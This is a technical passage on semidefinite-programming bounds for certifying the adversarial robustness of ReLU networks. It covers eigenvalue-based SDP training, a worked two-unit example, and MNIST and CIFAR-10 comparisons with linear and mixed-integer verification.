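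This way of removing a semidefinite constraint goes back to Helmberg and Rendl. *Revisiting Spectral Bundle Methods* (2020) presents the general form, in which the factor multiplying the eigenvalue must be large enough. Any number above the trace of every optimal solution is large enough, but for many SDPs that trace isn't known in advance. Here the limits on the diagonal give the factor $D$ directly.

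Both problems are now minimisations, so one optimiser can handle them together:

$$\min_{W,V,c}\; \sum_n \ell(V, W; x_n, y_n) + \sum_{a<b} \gamma_{ab} \Big[ D\, \lambda_{\max}^+\big(M^{ab} - \mathrm{diag}(c^{ab})\big) + \sum_i \max(c^{ab}_i, 0) \Big].$$

For MNIST images and 500 hidden units, $D = 1 + 784 + 500 = 1285$. The 45 vectors $c^{ab}$ add 57,825 variables to a network with 397,000 weights. When a weight update loosens the bound, further updates of $c$ can tighten it again.

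### The gradient of an eigenvalue

Let $q$ be a unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $B = M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$, so that $\lambda = q^\top B q$. A small change $\Delta$ in $B$ also changes $q$, but $q$ already maximises $q^\top B q$ among unit vectors, so the change in $q$ has no first-order effect on $\lambda$. To first order, $\lambda$ therefore changes by $q^\top \Delta\, q$.

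Split $q$ into $q_0$, $q_t$ and $q_r$, to match the constant, the pixels and the hidden units. For hidden unit $j$ and pixel $l$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial W_{jl}} = 2 v_j (q_0 + q_{r,j})\, q_{t,l}, \qquad \frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial v_j} = 2 (q_0 + q_{r,j}) \sum_l W_{jl}\, q_{t,l}, \qquad \frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial c_i} = -q_i^2 .$$

One eigenvector thus supplies the derivatives for all the weights. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, the eigenvalue term is flat and contributes nothing.

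We can interpret the derivative for $c$ by treating the matrix $D\,qq^\top$ as a guess at the best $P$. Its trace is $D$, but its diagonal entries $D q_i^2$ may be above or below the limit of 1. Where $c_i$ is positive, the derivative of the whole bracket with respect to $c_i$ is $1 - D q_i^2$, so gradient descent raises $c_i$ if $D q_i^2$ is above 1 and lowers it if $D q_i^2$ is below 1.

When several independent eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue has a kink, like a ReLU at zero. Dathathri and colleagues note that any of these top eigenvectors gives a valid subgradient, the substitute for a gradient at a kink. Such ties are to be expected. Liao and colleagues state the optimality conditions for SDPs, which here imply that every direction present in the best $P$ is a top eigenvector of $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ at the best $c$. If the best $P$ had rank one, dropping the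 rank condition would not have loosened the bound. So whenever dropping it does loosen the bound, the best $P$ has rank at least two, and at least two independent eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue at the best $c$.

### The two-unit example again

For the network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the matrix $M$ has five rows, in the order $1, t_1, t_2, r_1, r_2$, and its largest eigenvalue is $\sqrt6$. With $c = 0$, the bound on the rise in $f$ is therefore $\tfrac{5}{4}\sqrt6\,\epsilon \approx 3.06\epsilon$, which is looser than the spectral bound of $2.83\epsilon$.

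Setting every $c_i$ to 2 doesn't change the bound. The eigenvalue falls by 2, which lowers its term by $5 \times 2 = 10$, but the sum of the $c_i$ rises by 10. The bound can only improve if the entries of $c$ differ.

Gradient descent finds better values for the dual variables. The squared entries of the top eigenvector are $(\tfrac13, \tfrac12, 0, \tfrac1{12}, \tfrac1{12})$. Multiplying them by 5 gives a guess for the diagonal of $P$, about $(1.67, 2.5, 0, 0.42, 0.42)$. The entries for the constant and for $t_1$ are too large, so their dual variables should rise and the other three should fall. One step of size $\tfrac12$ lowers the bound to $2.57\epsilon$.

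| $c$ | Largest eigenvalue of $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ | Sum of the $c_i$ | Bound on the rise in $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ | 2.45 | 0 | $3.06\epsilon$ |
| $(2, 2, 2, 2, 2)$ | 0.45 | 10 | $3.06\epsilon$ |
| $(2.33, 2.75, 1.50, 1.71, 1.71)$, after one step | 0.06 | 10 | $2.57\epsilon$ |
| $(2,\, 2+\sqrt2,\, \sqrt2,\, \sqrt2,\, \sqrt2)$ | 0 | 9.66 | $2.41\epsilon$ |

The last row is optimal. With that $c$ and any vector $y = (y_0, t_1, t_2, r_1, r_2)$,

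$$y^\top (\mathrm{diag}(c) - M)\, y = 2(y_0 - t_1)^2 + \sqrt2\Big(r_1 - \tfrac{t_1 + t_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 + \sqrt2\Big(r_2 - \tfrac{t_1 - t_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 .$$

A sum of squares is never negative, so $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ has no positive eigenvalue. The bound is then a quarter of the sum of the $c_i$, or $(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon$. The unit vectors from the previous section reach this value in the SDP, so no other $c$ can give a smaller bound.

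The three squares vanish together for two independent vectors, $(1, 1, 0, \tfrac1{\sqrt2}, \tfrac1{\sqrt2})$ and $(0, 0, 1, \tfrac1{\sqrt2}, -\tfrac1{\sqrt2})$, so the top eigenvalue has multiplicity two. Adding the outer products of the two vectors gives the best $P$, which has ones on its diagonal. Neither outer product has this diagonal alone, so a gradient step that uses only the first vector will move $c$ away from the optimum even when $c$ is already there. Subgradient methods need shrinking steps to converge to such a point.

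### The classification loss

Raghunathan and colleagues tried both cross-entropy and hinge loss, and chose hinge loss for this network. The hinge loss is zero when the true class leads every wrong class by at least 1, and it grows linearly with any shortfall. An attacker can reduce the lead over a wrong class $a$ by at most $\epsilon L_{ay}$, so the attack can raise the hinge loss by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the nine slope limits $L_{ay}$. The hinge loss plus a large enough multiple of the penalty is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case hinge loss, as certified training requires.

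The hinge loss also fixes the scale of the weights. Multiplying all second-layer weights by ten multiplies both the leads and the slope limits by ten, so every certificate stays the same. The penalty alone would shrink the weights to zero, but the hinge loss counteracts this because it increases as leads fall below 1.

The box size $\epsilon$ affects training through the strength of the penalty and does not appear in the objective itself. Raghunathan and colleagues tuned their settings to reduce the error under a PGD attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$. They used the same penalty strength for every pair of classes and settled on $\gamma_{ab} = 0.05$.

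### One training step

Most of the computation goes into finding top eigenvectors. The *Lanczos method* finds one by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and combining the results. For $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$, each multiplication needs one product with $W$ and one with $W^\top$, which is about as much computation as passing a single image forwards and backwards through the first layer. A full eigendecomposition needs far more, and the amount grows with the cube of the number of rows.

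Even so, 45 eigenvectors per step would be slow, so each step uses only a random fifth of the pairs:

1. Compute the hinge loss on some training images, and its gradient, by ordinary backpropagation.
2. Pick one of the ten classes at random, and form $M^{ab} - \mathrm{diag}(c^{ab})$ for the nine pairs that contain it.
3. Find the top eigenvalue and eigenvector of each of the nine matrices with the Lanczos method. If it fails to converge on a matrix, decompose that matrix in full.
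4. Turn the nine eigenvectors into gradients for $W$, $V$ and the nine vectors $c^{ab}$, using the formulas above.
5. Update the weights and these nine vectors with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

Each pair comes up once every five steps on average. The Lanczos method occasionally fails when the two largest eigenvalues are very close together, and minimising over $c$ tends to bring them together, so the full decomposition is needed as a fallback. The learning rate starts at $10^{-3}$ and falls by a factor of ten every 30 epochs (passes through the training images) until it reaches $10^{-5}$.

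### Weighting the pairs of classes

Whether an image gets a certificate depends only on the wrong class with the largest upper bound on its lead under attack. Some pairs of classes are much easier to keep apart than others, and Raghunathan and colleagues saw that certain pairs produced the largest bound far more often than the rest. Penalizing all pairs equally flattens the difference in scores even between classes the network would rarely confuse, which uses up capacity for little gain.

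They therefore set $\gamma_{ab} = w_{ab}\gamma$, where $w_{ab}$ is the share of training images for which the pair $(a,b)$ gives the largest bounded lead, and recomputed the shares every 20 epochs. The resulting network had both a lower certified error and a lower error under PGD attack than the one with equal weights. Part of the gain may instead come from a weaker penalty, because the shares add up to one and so make the average penalty much smaller unless $\gamma$ is raised to compensate. Raghunathan and colleagues do not report a comparison at equal total strength.

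### The certificate obtained during training

At any point in training, the current weights and the current $c$ give a bound on every lead:

$$f_a(\tilde{x}) - f_b(\tilde{x}) \;\le\; f_a(x) - f_b(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{4} \Big[ D\, \lambda_{\max}^+\big(M^{ab} - \mathrm{diag}(c^{ab})\big) + \sum_i \max(c^{ab}_i, 0) \Big].$$

The bracketed term is already part of the training loss, so computing a certified error for the whole network takes 45 eigenvalue computations instead of eight hours of SDP solving. Raghunathan and colleagues used this error to track robustness across epochs and compare settings.

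They also solved the SDPs fully for the trained network and found that the certificate from training was very close to the fully solved one, although they show this only in a plot and don't report the size of the gap. The falling learning rate probably helped, because the weights hardly change in the last epochs and $c$ has time to adjust to them.

The proof that any $c$ is valid assumes the exact largest eigenvalue, but the Lanczos method approaches that eigenvalue from below, so its estimate can be slightly too low and the certificate slightly too optimistic. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the bound multiplies the eigenvalue by $\epsilon D / 4 \approx 32$, so an error of 0.001 shifts a bounded lead by about 0.03. A shift this small hardly affects a gradient step but could matter for a proof. Dathathri and colleagues later used a similar eigenvalue bound to certify networks after training, and they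 switched to an exact decomposition for their final certificates.

### Limits of the design

A single penalty has to cover all inputs, so it also counts steepness at inputs that are just noise and for patterns of active units that no input can produce. Training therefore discourages networks whose units offset each other or are active at different inputs, including some networks that are robust.

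The method also applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The gradient of such a network contains a single set of activation derivatives, so multiplying it by the attacker's directions $t$ gives a quadratic expression, which a matrix of pairwise products can represent. A second hidden layer adds another set of derivatives, so the expression contains products of three variables, which $\langle M, P \rangle$ cannot represent.

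The computation grows with the number of classes and the size of the matrix. A problem with 100 classes has 4,950 pairs. Each step would compute 99 eigenvectors, so each pair would be included only once in 50 steps. With the same inputs and hidden layer as before, the vectors $c^{ab}$ would hold about 6.4 million numbers, for a network with fewer than half a million weights. Larger images also make each matrix larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so $D$ would be 3,573 with 500 hidden units, and each full decomposition would take more than 20 times as long as on MNIST.

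## What the trained network achieved on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues published their method's results on MNIST in 2018. They trained five networks of the same shape with different objectives, then measured each network's error under attack and certified error on the 10,000 test images.

### Five networks of one shape

Each network had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 units and ten outputs. Wider hidden layers did not improve accuracy much. The networks differed in the classification loss and in what training added to it:

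| Network | Classification loss | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | None |
| Frobenius | Hinge | $0.08\,(\lVert W\rVert_F + \lVert v\rVert_2)$ |
| Spectral | Hinge | $0.09\,(\lVert W\rVert_2 + \lVert v\rVert_2)$ |
| Adversarial | Cross-entropy | Half the loss at the points PGD finds |
| SDP-trained | Hinge | The gradient SDP penalty |

The Frobenius and spectral networks show whether a penalty that is easier to compute could replace the SDP penalty. Each of their penalties is the sum of the two layers' norms. The corresponding bound uses the product of those norms, which is also small when the sum is small.

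The adversarially trained network shows how robust this architecture can become when its robustness doesn't have to be certified. Madry and colleagues had proposed training on the adversarial loss alone, but mixing in the ordinary loss worked better here. During training, PGD took 40 steps of size 0.1 in a box with $\epsilon = 0.3$, three times as wide as the box used for testing.

Raghunathan and colleagues tuned all five networks on PGD error, which is a fair basis for comparing them under attack but a less natural one for comparing certificates. The SDP-trained network might have reached a lower certified error if its settings had been chosen to minimize that error. The paper also reports only one network per objective, so a difference of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

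PGD from five random starting points per image gave the lower bound on worst-case error. The attack maximised the cross-entropy loss even on networks trained with hinge loss, because PGD on the hinge loss worked badly. This is probably because the hinge loss is flat once the true class has a clear lead, which leaves no gradient to follow. Attacking the hinge loss would have made the three hinge-trained networks look more robust than they were.

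The upper bound came from the gradient SDP. The four networks whose training produced no certificate required solving this SDP in full, which took about eight hours per network.

### The 35% certificate

The SDP-trained network misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ its certified error was 35%. Raghunathan and colleagues give its error under PGD as 15% in their table and 16% in their text.

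In round numbers, the network had a certificate for 6,500 of the 10,000 images. It misclassified 420 without any attack, and PGD changed the prediction on about 1,100 more. The remaining images, about 2,000, withstood PGD but had no certificate.

In tests, the network was substantially robust to the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong attack that searches by iterative optimisation, as well as to PGD. Its training had used none of the three.

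The networks trained with norm penalties did much worse. PGD caused more errors on the Frobenius and spectral networks than the certified maximum for any attack on the SDP-trained network. PGD gives a lower bound on a network's worst-case error and the certificate gives an upper bound, so this comparison holds however loose the bounds are. The SDP penalty was therefore a better training objective than either norm penalty, at least with these settings.

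The gap between the gradient SDP bound and the PGD error varied a lot across the five networks. On the Frobenius network, the bound was fairly close to the PGD error, but that error was high, so the certificate was accurate and the network was vulnerable. The adversarial network had a PGD error of only 11% but a far higher certified error, so nobody could tell from these two numbers whether it was robust. Only the SDP-trained network had both a low PGD error and a bound reasonably close to it.

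All the networks had the same architecture and were evaluated with the same bound, so the better certificate must come from training. The comparison with the adversarial network can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the classification loss, because one network used hinge loss and the other cross-entropy. But the Frobenius and spectral networks also used hinge loss and were not robust, so hinge loss alone does not explain the result.

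All these figures are for $\epsilon = 0.1$. The bound on an attacker's gain grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, so the 35% figure does not apply to the box with $\epsilon = 0.3$, which Madry and colleagues had used to test their own network.

### Depth, convolution and the looseness of the bound

That network was a fairly large four-layer convolutional network, trained adversarially with PGD. It had no certificate, but the strongest of several attacks at $\epsilon = 0.3$ caused an error of only 11%. Raghunathan and colleagues treated this as a rough limit on what was possible. Their own network had a higher error in a much smaller box, and they asked how much of the gap came from training on a conservative bound and how much from having only one hidden layer.

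They used the adversarial network as an intermediate case because it had the same architecture as the SDP-trained network and nearly the same training as the network of Madry and colleagues. Replacing SDP training with adversarial training lowered the PGD error from 16% to 11% at $\epsilon = 0.1$. With the larger architecture, the error was still 11% at $\epsilon = 0.3$. They concluded that most of the gap arose because their network was shallower.

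But the larger network was also convolutional, and later results suggest that the convolutions mattered more than the depth. In their follow-up paper on semidefinite relaxations, Raghunathan and colleagues adversarially trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. Its PGD error was 9%, only slightly below the 11% for one hidden layer. They contrast this with an error of less than 3% for a convolutional network with the same number of layers and similar training. The comparison between the two fully connected networks is imperfect because the deeper one had fewer hidden units in total.

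The argument about depth also concerns only the error under attack. During training, a conservative bound can steer the optimiser towards a worse network, and the difference between 16% and 11% is a rough measure of that effect. After training, the bound can also overstate the finished network's error. The gap between 16% and 35% includes this overstatement, but comparing PGD errors across architectures does not measure it. It turned out to be large, since the activation SDP bound later gave a certified error of 20% for the same network on a random sample of test images.

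Raghunathan and colleagues had very few exact verification results to compare with. Carlini and colleagues had computed optimal attacks on a version of the Madry network with only 72 hidden nodes, for ten images. This small network misclassified four of the images without any attack, and the attacks at $\epsilon = 0.05$ changed two of its six correct predictions. Raghunathan and colleagues describe their network as substantially better. It probably was, given its 4.2% clean error, but ten images are too few to estimate how much more robust it was.

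### The network trained on the linear bound

Wong and Kolter's work on linear relaxations appeared shortly after the first version of the semidefinite paper. To allow a direct comparison, they used their method to train a network with the same 500 hidden units and gave it to Raghunathan and colleagues, who evaluated both networks with both bounds at $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| Network | PGD error | Certified error, gradient SDP bound | Certified error, linear bound |
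|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-trained | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

With the architecture held fixed, the SDP-trained network had lower error under attack, while the network trained on the linear bound had a lower certified bound on error. From the table, the worst-case error is between 15% and 35% for the first network and between 22% and 26% for the second. These ranges overlap, so the results do not settle which network was more robust. Raghunathan and colleagues called the approaches "comparable, but complementary", and the overlap supports "comparable".

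"Complementary" here means that each bound works on the network trained against it and is almost useless on the other. The linear bound leaves 99% of images uncertified on the SDP-trained network, even though the PGD attack succeeds on only 15%. The linear bound is loose there because many of the network's ReLUs are unstable, meaning they can switch on or off within the box. In the follow-up paper, Raghunathan and colleagues report that about 75% of hidden units are unstable for a typical input in the SDP-trained network, compared with 20% in the network trained on the linear bound.

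With 500 hidden units, that is about 375 loose units against 100. Suppose a loose unit's input ranges from $-a$ to $a$. When the input is 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows an output of up to $a/2$. In the relaxed problem, an attacker can gain such an excess on every loose unit with a positive weight towards the wrong class. SDP training does nothing to reduce the number of loose units, because its penalty is computed as if every unit could switch on or off.

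The gradient SDP bound fails on the network trained on the linear bound because that training restricts the network only inside the boxes around the training images. The network may be steep elsewhere, and the gradient SDP bound has to hold there too.

Wong and Kolter also call the bounds complementary, but they are referring to a trade-off between accuracy and provable robustness. On the small architecture, they found that their method gave a lower certified error but a higher error on unaltered images. This trade-off could exist even if both bounds worked equally well on every network.

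Both groups suggested combining the approaches. The simplest way would be to compute both bounds for a finished network and count an image as certified if either bound certifies it, which is valid because each certificate is a proof. This would hardly have helped the SDP-trained network. In the table, the linear bound certifies only about 1% of its images, so the combined certified error would still be at least 34%. On the other network, the gradient SDP bound certifies about 7% of images. Even if none of those already had a certificate, the certified error would fall by at most four percentage points, because the PGD attack already causes errors on 22% of images. A larger improvement would have to come from using both bounds during training.

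### The convolutional result

The linear bound also applies to deeper and convolutional networks, a practical advantage that the comparison at equal size leaves out. At the time, Raghunathan and colleagues quoted a certified error of 5.7% for a four-layer convolutional network trained with this bound. The published version of Wong and Kolter's paper gives 5.82%, with an error of 1.80% on unaltered images. The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 channels, followed by two fully connected layers.

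This is much better than 35%, but it is weak evidence that linear bounds are better than semidefinite ones. Training on the linear bound gave 26% on the small network and under 6% on the convolutional one, so most of the improvement over 35% came from the change of architecture. Wong and Kolter say that their advantage is probably due to the kinds of network their method can handle. That was still reason enough to choose the linear bound for someone who wanted a certified classifier in 2018.

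MNIST is also an unusually easy dataset for this kind of robustness. Wong and Kolter point out that binarising the input, or turning each pixel fully black or fully white, is already a reasonable defence there. When they trained the same convolutional architecture at the same $\epsilon$ on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset with images of the same size, the certified error was 34.53%. Raghunathan and colleagues evaluated SDP training only on MNIST, so their results give no direct evidence of how it would perform on harder images. The certified error on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$ has since fallen with seven-layer convolutional networks, to 1.48% in *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) and 1.47% in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

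## Certifying networks that were not trained for it

The gradient SDP bound and the linear bound each certified the network trained with it and almost no others. Later in 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues published the activation SDP bound, which relaxes the ReLU equations directly and is computed separately for each image.

### The ReLU as a quadratic constraint

A ReLU with input $\hat z$ has the output $z = \max(\hat z, 0)$ exactly when

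$$z(z - \hat z) = 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

The equation forces $z$ to be either $0$ or $\hat z$, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The pixel constraint $l \le x \le u$ is equivalent to the quadratic constraint $(x-l)(x-u) \le 0$, or $x^2 \le (l+u)x - lu$. The worst-case margin is now the maximum of a linear function under linear and quadratic constraints, and the problem is still exact.

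To relax it, stack the constant 1, the pixels $x$ and the hidden activations $z$ into one vector, and let $P$ stand for the matrix of all products of two entries. Write $P[x]$ for the block that holds the products of 1 with the pixels, $P[xz^\top]$ for the products of pixels with hidden units, and so on. Every constraint is linear in these entries. For one hidden layer, with $v$ again holding the weights to the wrong class minus the weights to the true class, the bound is

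$$\begin{aligned} \max_{P \succeq 0}\;\; & v^\top P[z] \\ \text{subject to}\;\; & P[z] \ge 0, \quad P[z] \ge W P[x], \quad \mathrm{diag}(P[zz^\top]) = \mathrm{diag}(W P[xz^\top]), \\ & \mathrm{diag}(P[xx^\top]) \le (l+u) \odot P[x] - l \odot u, \quad P[1] = 1, \end{aligned}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Real products would give a matrix of rank one, and the SDP drops that condition.

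For the MNIST networks with 500 hidden units, $P$ has 1,285 rows, as in the gradient SDP. But the limits $l$ and $u$ depend on the image, so each combination of image and wrong class needs its own program.

The relaxation is no longer limited to networks with one hidden layer. The activations of a second hidden layer are added to the same vector, and their ReLU equations multiply them only by themselves and by the previous layer's activations, so no product involves more than two variables. Deeper networks do need limits on the activations of each hidden layer, which Raghunathan and colleagues computed with interval arithmetic. These limits are loose, but without them the bound failed to certify more than 90% of images.

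### What the relaxed problem allows

As in the gradient SDP, $P$ is a matrix of inner products between vectors. A unit vector $e$ represents the constant 1. Each pixel and hidden unit also has a vector, whose component along $e$ is the value of that pixel or unit. For an actual input and its activations, all the vectors lie along $e$, but the relaxation also allows them to point in other directions.

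The ReLU equation becomes the condition that $z$ is perpendicular to $z - \hat z$, which places the tip of $z$ on a sphere with $\hat z$ as a diameter. The point of this sphere that lies farthest along $e$ gives the unit the value

$$\tfrac12 \big( \langle \hat z, e \rangle + \|\hat z\| \big).$$

If $\hat z$ lies along $e$, this is the correct ReLU output. Otherwise, the length of $\hat z$ exceeds its value and the output is too large. The pixel limits restrict this excess by confining each pixel's vector to a ball of radius $(u-l)/2$ around $\tfrac12(l+u)e$. Limits on hidden units do the same for the layers above.

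In the two-unit example, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the two outputs add up to

$$\langle x_1, e \rangle + \tfrac12\big( \|x_1 + x_2\| + \|x_1 - x_2\| \big).$$

At the origin, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have length at most $\epsilon$. The squared lengths of their sum and difference add up to at most $4\epsilon^2$, so the lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2\,\epsilon$, and the SDP bound is $(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon \approx 2.41\epsilon$. The linear relaxation gives $3\epsilon$ because each unit's triangle allows the largest excess regardless of the other unit. In the SDP, the maximum length of $x_1 - x_2$ decreases as $x_1 + x_2$ gets longer.

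At $x = (1,0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the relaxed output is largest when $x_1 = 1.1e$ and $x_2$ is perpendicular to it with length 0.1. This gives $1.1 + \sqrt{1.22} \approx 2.205$. Without an attack, $f(x) = 2$, so the bound on the rise is about $2.05\epsilon$. The same calculation at $(-1,0)$ gives $0.10\epsilon$.

| Largest rise in $f$, in units of $\epsilon$ (with $\epsilon = 0.1$) | $x = (0,0)$ | $x = (1,0)$ | $x = (-1,0)$ |
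|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Activation SDP bound | 2.41 | 2.05 | 0.10 |
| Gradient SDP bound | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The activation SDP bound matches the gradient SDP bound at the origin and improves on it elsewhere, because it uses the position of the image. Away from the origin, both hidden units are stable, so the linear relaxation is exact, while the SDP is slightly loose. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation is tighter than the SDP for a single ReLU. The triangle's upper line is a linear inequality in the entries of $P$, so one could add it to the SDP, but their basic version leaves it out.

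Despite this small excess, the activation SDP bound certifies both borderline cases considered earlier. When the wrong class trailed by 0.22 at $(1,0)$, only the linear relaxation could certify the image, and when it trailed by 0.25 at the origin, only the gradient SDP bound could. The activation SDP bound limits the rise to 0.205 in the first case and 0.241 in the second, which is less than the gap in each.

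### Random weights

The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the linear relaxation can grow with network size. Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for a network with $d$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$, $m$ hidden units, random first-layer weights of $+1$ or $-1$, and an output that adds up the hidden units.

Each hidden unit's input ranges from $-d$ to $d$. In the linear relaxation, every triangle allows an output of $d/2$ even when the input is zero, so the bound is at least $md/2$. In the SDP, the vector $z$ lies on a sphere with $\hat z$ as a diameter, so $z$ is never longer than $\hat z$. From this, Raghunathan and colleagues derive an upper limit of $\sqrt d\, \|W\|_2 \|v\|_2$ on the SDP bound. The spectral norm of a random sign matrix is close to $\sqrt m + \sqrt d$, so the limit is about $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$.

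With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the linear bound is at least 196,000, while the SDP bound is at most about 31,500. The true maximum is not much lower than the SDP bound, since an attacker can reach an output of around 14,000 by setting each pixel to the sign of the sum of its weights.

The limit $\sqrt d\, \|W\|_2 \|v\|_2$ is the spectral bound at $x = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$, and the gradient SDP bound never exceeds the spectral bound either. The theorem therefore separates both semidefinite bounds from the linear one, but it can't explain why the activation SDP bound does better than the gradient SDP bound on trained networks. Trained weights also aren't random, so the size of the advantage in practice has to be measured experimentally.

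### Three trained networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the bound on three networks, using 1,000 random MNIST test images at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The SDP-trained network and one that Wong and Kolter had trained on the linear bound each had one hidden layer of 500 units. The third was the fully connected network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, trained on a mixture of ordinary loss and PGD loss at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

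| | SDP-trained | Trained on the linear bound | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD error | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Certified error, activation SDP bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Certified error, linear bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Certified error, gradient SDP bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The new bound lowered the SDP-trained network's certified error from 35% to 20% without any change to its weights. At least three quarters of the gap between its PGD error and its original certificate was therefore looseness in the bound. The second network's certified error fell by only two percentage points, but given its PGD error, it could have fallen by at most four. The new bound was tighter than even the bound this network had been trained to satisfy.

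Only the third network is fully verification-agnostic, because its training used no bound. On this network, the linear bound certified none of the images and the activation SDP bound certified 82%.

The linear bound needs a network with few unstable ReLUs, and the gradient SDP bound needs one that is fairly flat over the whole input space. Training with either of these older bounds produces the condition that bound needs. The activation SDP bound can tolerate many unstable units because $P$ constrains their excesses jointly. It is also unaffected by steepness far from the image.

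This tighter bound takes longer to compute. Each SDP took about 25 minutes on a four-core CPU, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. Even with a single SDP per image, 1,000 images would take more than 17 days on one such machine. The gradient SDP bound takes about eight hours to compute, but a single computation covers every image.

On the adversarially trained network, half of the 18% of images that lacked a certificate withstood PGD. Under attack, the true class led by an average of 1.2 on these images, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones, and Raghunathan and colleagues suggested that a stronger attack might succeed on many of them. In a later test, however, Dathathri and colleagues replaced the interval limits on the hidden layers with tighter ones from CROWN, a method that propagates linear functions through the network. The share of certified images rose from 83.0% to 91.2%,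 against a PGD accuracy of 93.4%. About four fifths of the images that had withstood PGD without a certificate were therefore robust, and the looser limits had prevented the proof.

### Exhaustive search on the SDP-trained network

A complete verifier also doesn't require a network to be trained for verification. Tjeng and colleagues encode each unstable ReLU with a variable that is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on, then use a solver to search through the combinations in the resulting mixed-integer program. They ran the verifier on the SDP-trained network for the whole MNIST test set at $\epsilon = 0.1$, limiting the solver to 20 minutes per image.

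The solver found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the images, versus 11.51% for PGD. It proved 69.19% robust and ran out of time on the remaining 16.45%, so the certified error was 30.81%, compared with 34.77% from the gradient SDP bound. The gradient SDP bound certified 372 of the images on which the solver timed out, and counting these as certified lowers the error to about 27.1%.

The solver took an average of 312 seconds per image on this small network, more than twice as long as on the adversarially trained convolutional network, which has almost ten times as many ReLUs. On average, 298 of the small network's 500 hidden units were possibly unstable. Each unstable unit adds to the search, and SDP training does nothing to reduce their number. The solver also could never rule out a wrong class in advance.

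Tjeng and colleagues also assume a slightly weaker attacker, who must keep every pixel between 0 and 1. This can only make certification easier, so it does not explain why the activation SDP bound's figure is lower, at 20%.

Dathathri and colleagues later narrowed the range further with their own solver for the activation SDP bound. They verified 85.2% of 500 test images for the SDP-trained network, and its accuracy under PGD was 86.4%, so its worst-case error on those images is between 13.6% and 14.8%. For the network trained on the linear bound, verified accuracy on the same images was 80.2% and PGD accuracy was 81.2%.

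These results show that the SDP-trained network is the more robust of the two on these images, a question the original certificates had left open. Its proved accuracy is higher than the other network's accuracy under attack. It is also more accurate without an attack, at 97.6% against 92.8%. The SDP-trained network had looked worse when each network was judged by the bound it was trained on, with a certified error of 35% against 22%.

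The improvement from 80% to 85.2% on the SDP-trained network shouldn't all be attributed to a better bound. With one hidden layer, interval arithmetic already gives exact limits on the inputs of the hidden units, so CROWN cannot tighten them. The two tests must differ in some other way, because the linear bound certified 39.5% of images in the second and only 3% in the first. One possible reason is the range of pixel values, since an attacker who has to keep pixels between 0 and 1 can only brighten a black background pixel.

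### The same relaxation on convolutional networks

A standard interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations. Dathathri and colleagues avoided this by working in the dual, with the same eigenvalue bound that makes SDP training possible. They give each constraint a nonnegative multiplier. For fixed multipliers $\eta$, the objective and the constraints combine into a single quadratic function of the activations, with a constant term $c(\eta)$ and a matrix $M(\eta)$. Once every activation is rescaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$, the worst-case margin is at most

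$$c(\eta) + \tfrac12 \Big[ (N+1)\, \lambda_{\max}^+\big(M(\eta) - \mathrm{diag}(\kappa)\big) + \sum_i \kappa_i \Big]$$

for any nonnegative $\eta$ and $\kappa$, where $N$ is the number of activations, including the pixels. Unlike in SDP training, the weights are fixed, and the optimiser looks for new multipliers for each image and wrong class.

Each step of the Lanczos method takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network, and memory grows linearly with the number of activations. On ten images whose SDPs were small enough to solve exactly, the method's bound was on average 0.10 above the SDP optimum, while the optimum was 0.80 above the margin that PGD found. Most of the gap between the bound and the PGD margin therefore comes from the relaxation or from weak attacks, not from incomplete optimisation.

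The main tests used two convolutional architectures. The smaller has about 200,000 weights and 10,000 activations, and the larger about 2 million weights and 20,000 activations. The table gives accuracies on 500 test images.

| Dataset and box | Network and training | No attack | PGD | Verified, activation SDP bound | Verified, linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Smaller, adversarial | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
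| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Smaller, mixed loss | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Smaller, mixed loss, wider box | 67.8% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Larger, adversarial | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Larger, adversarial, wider box | 72.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

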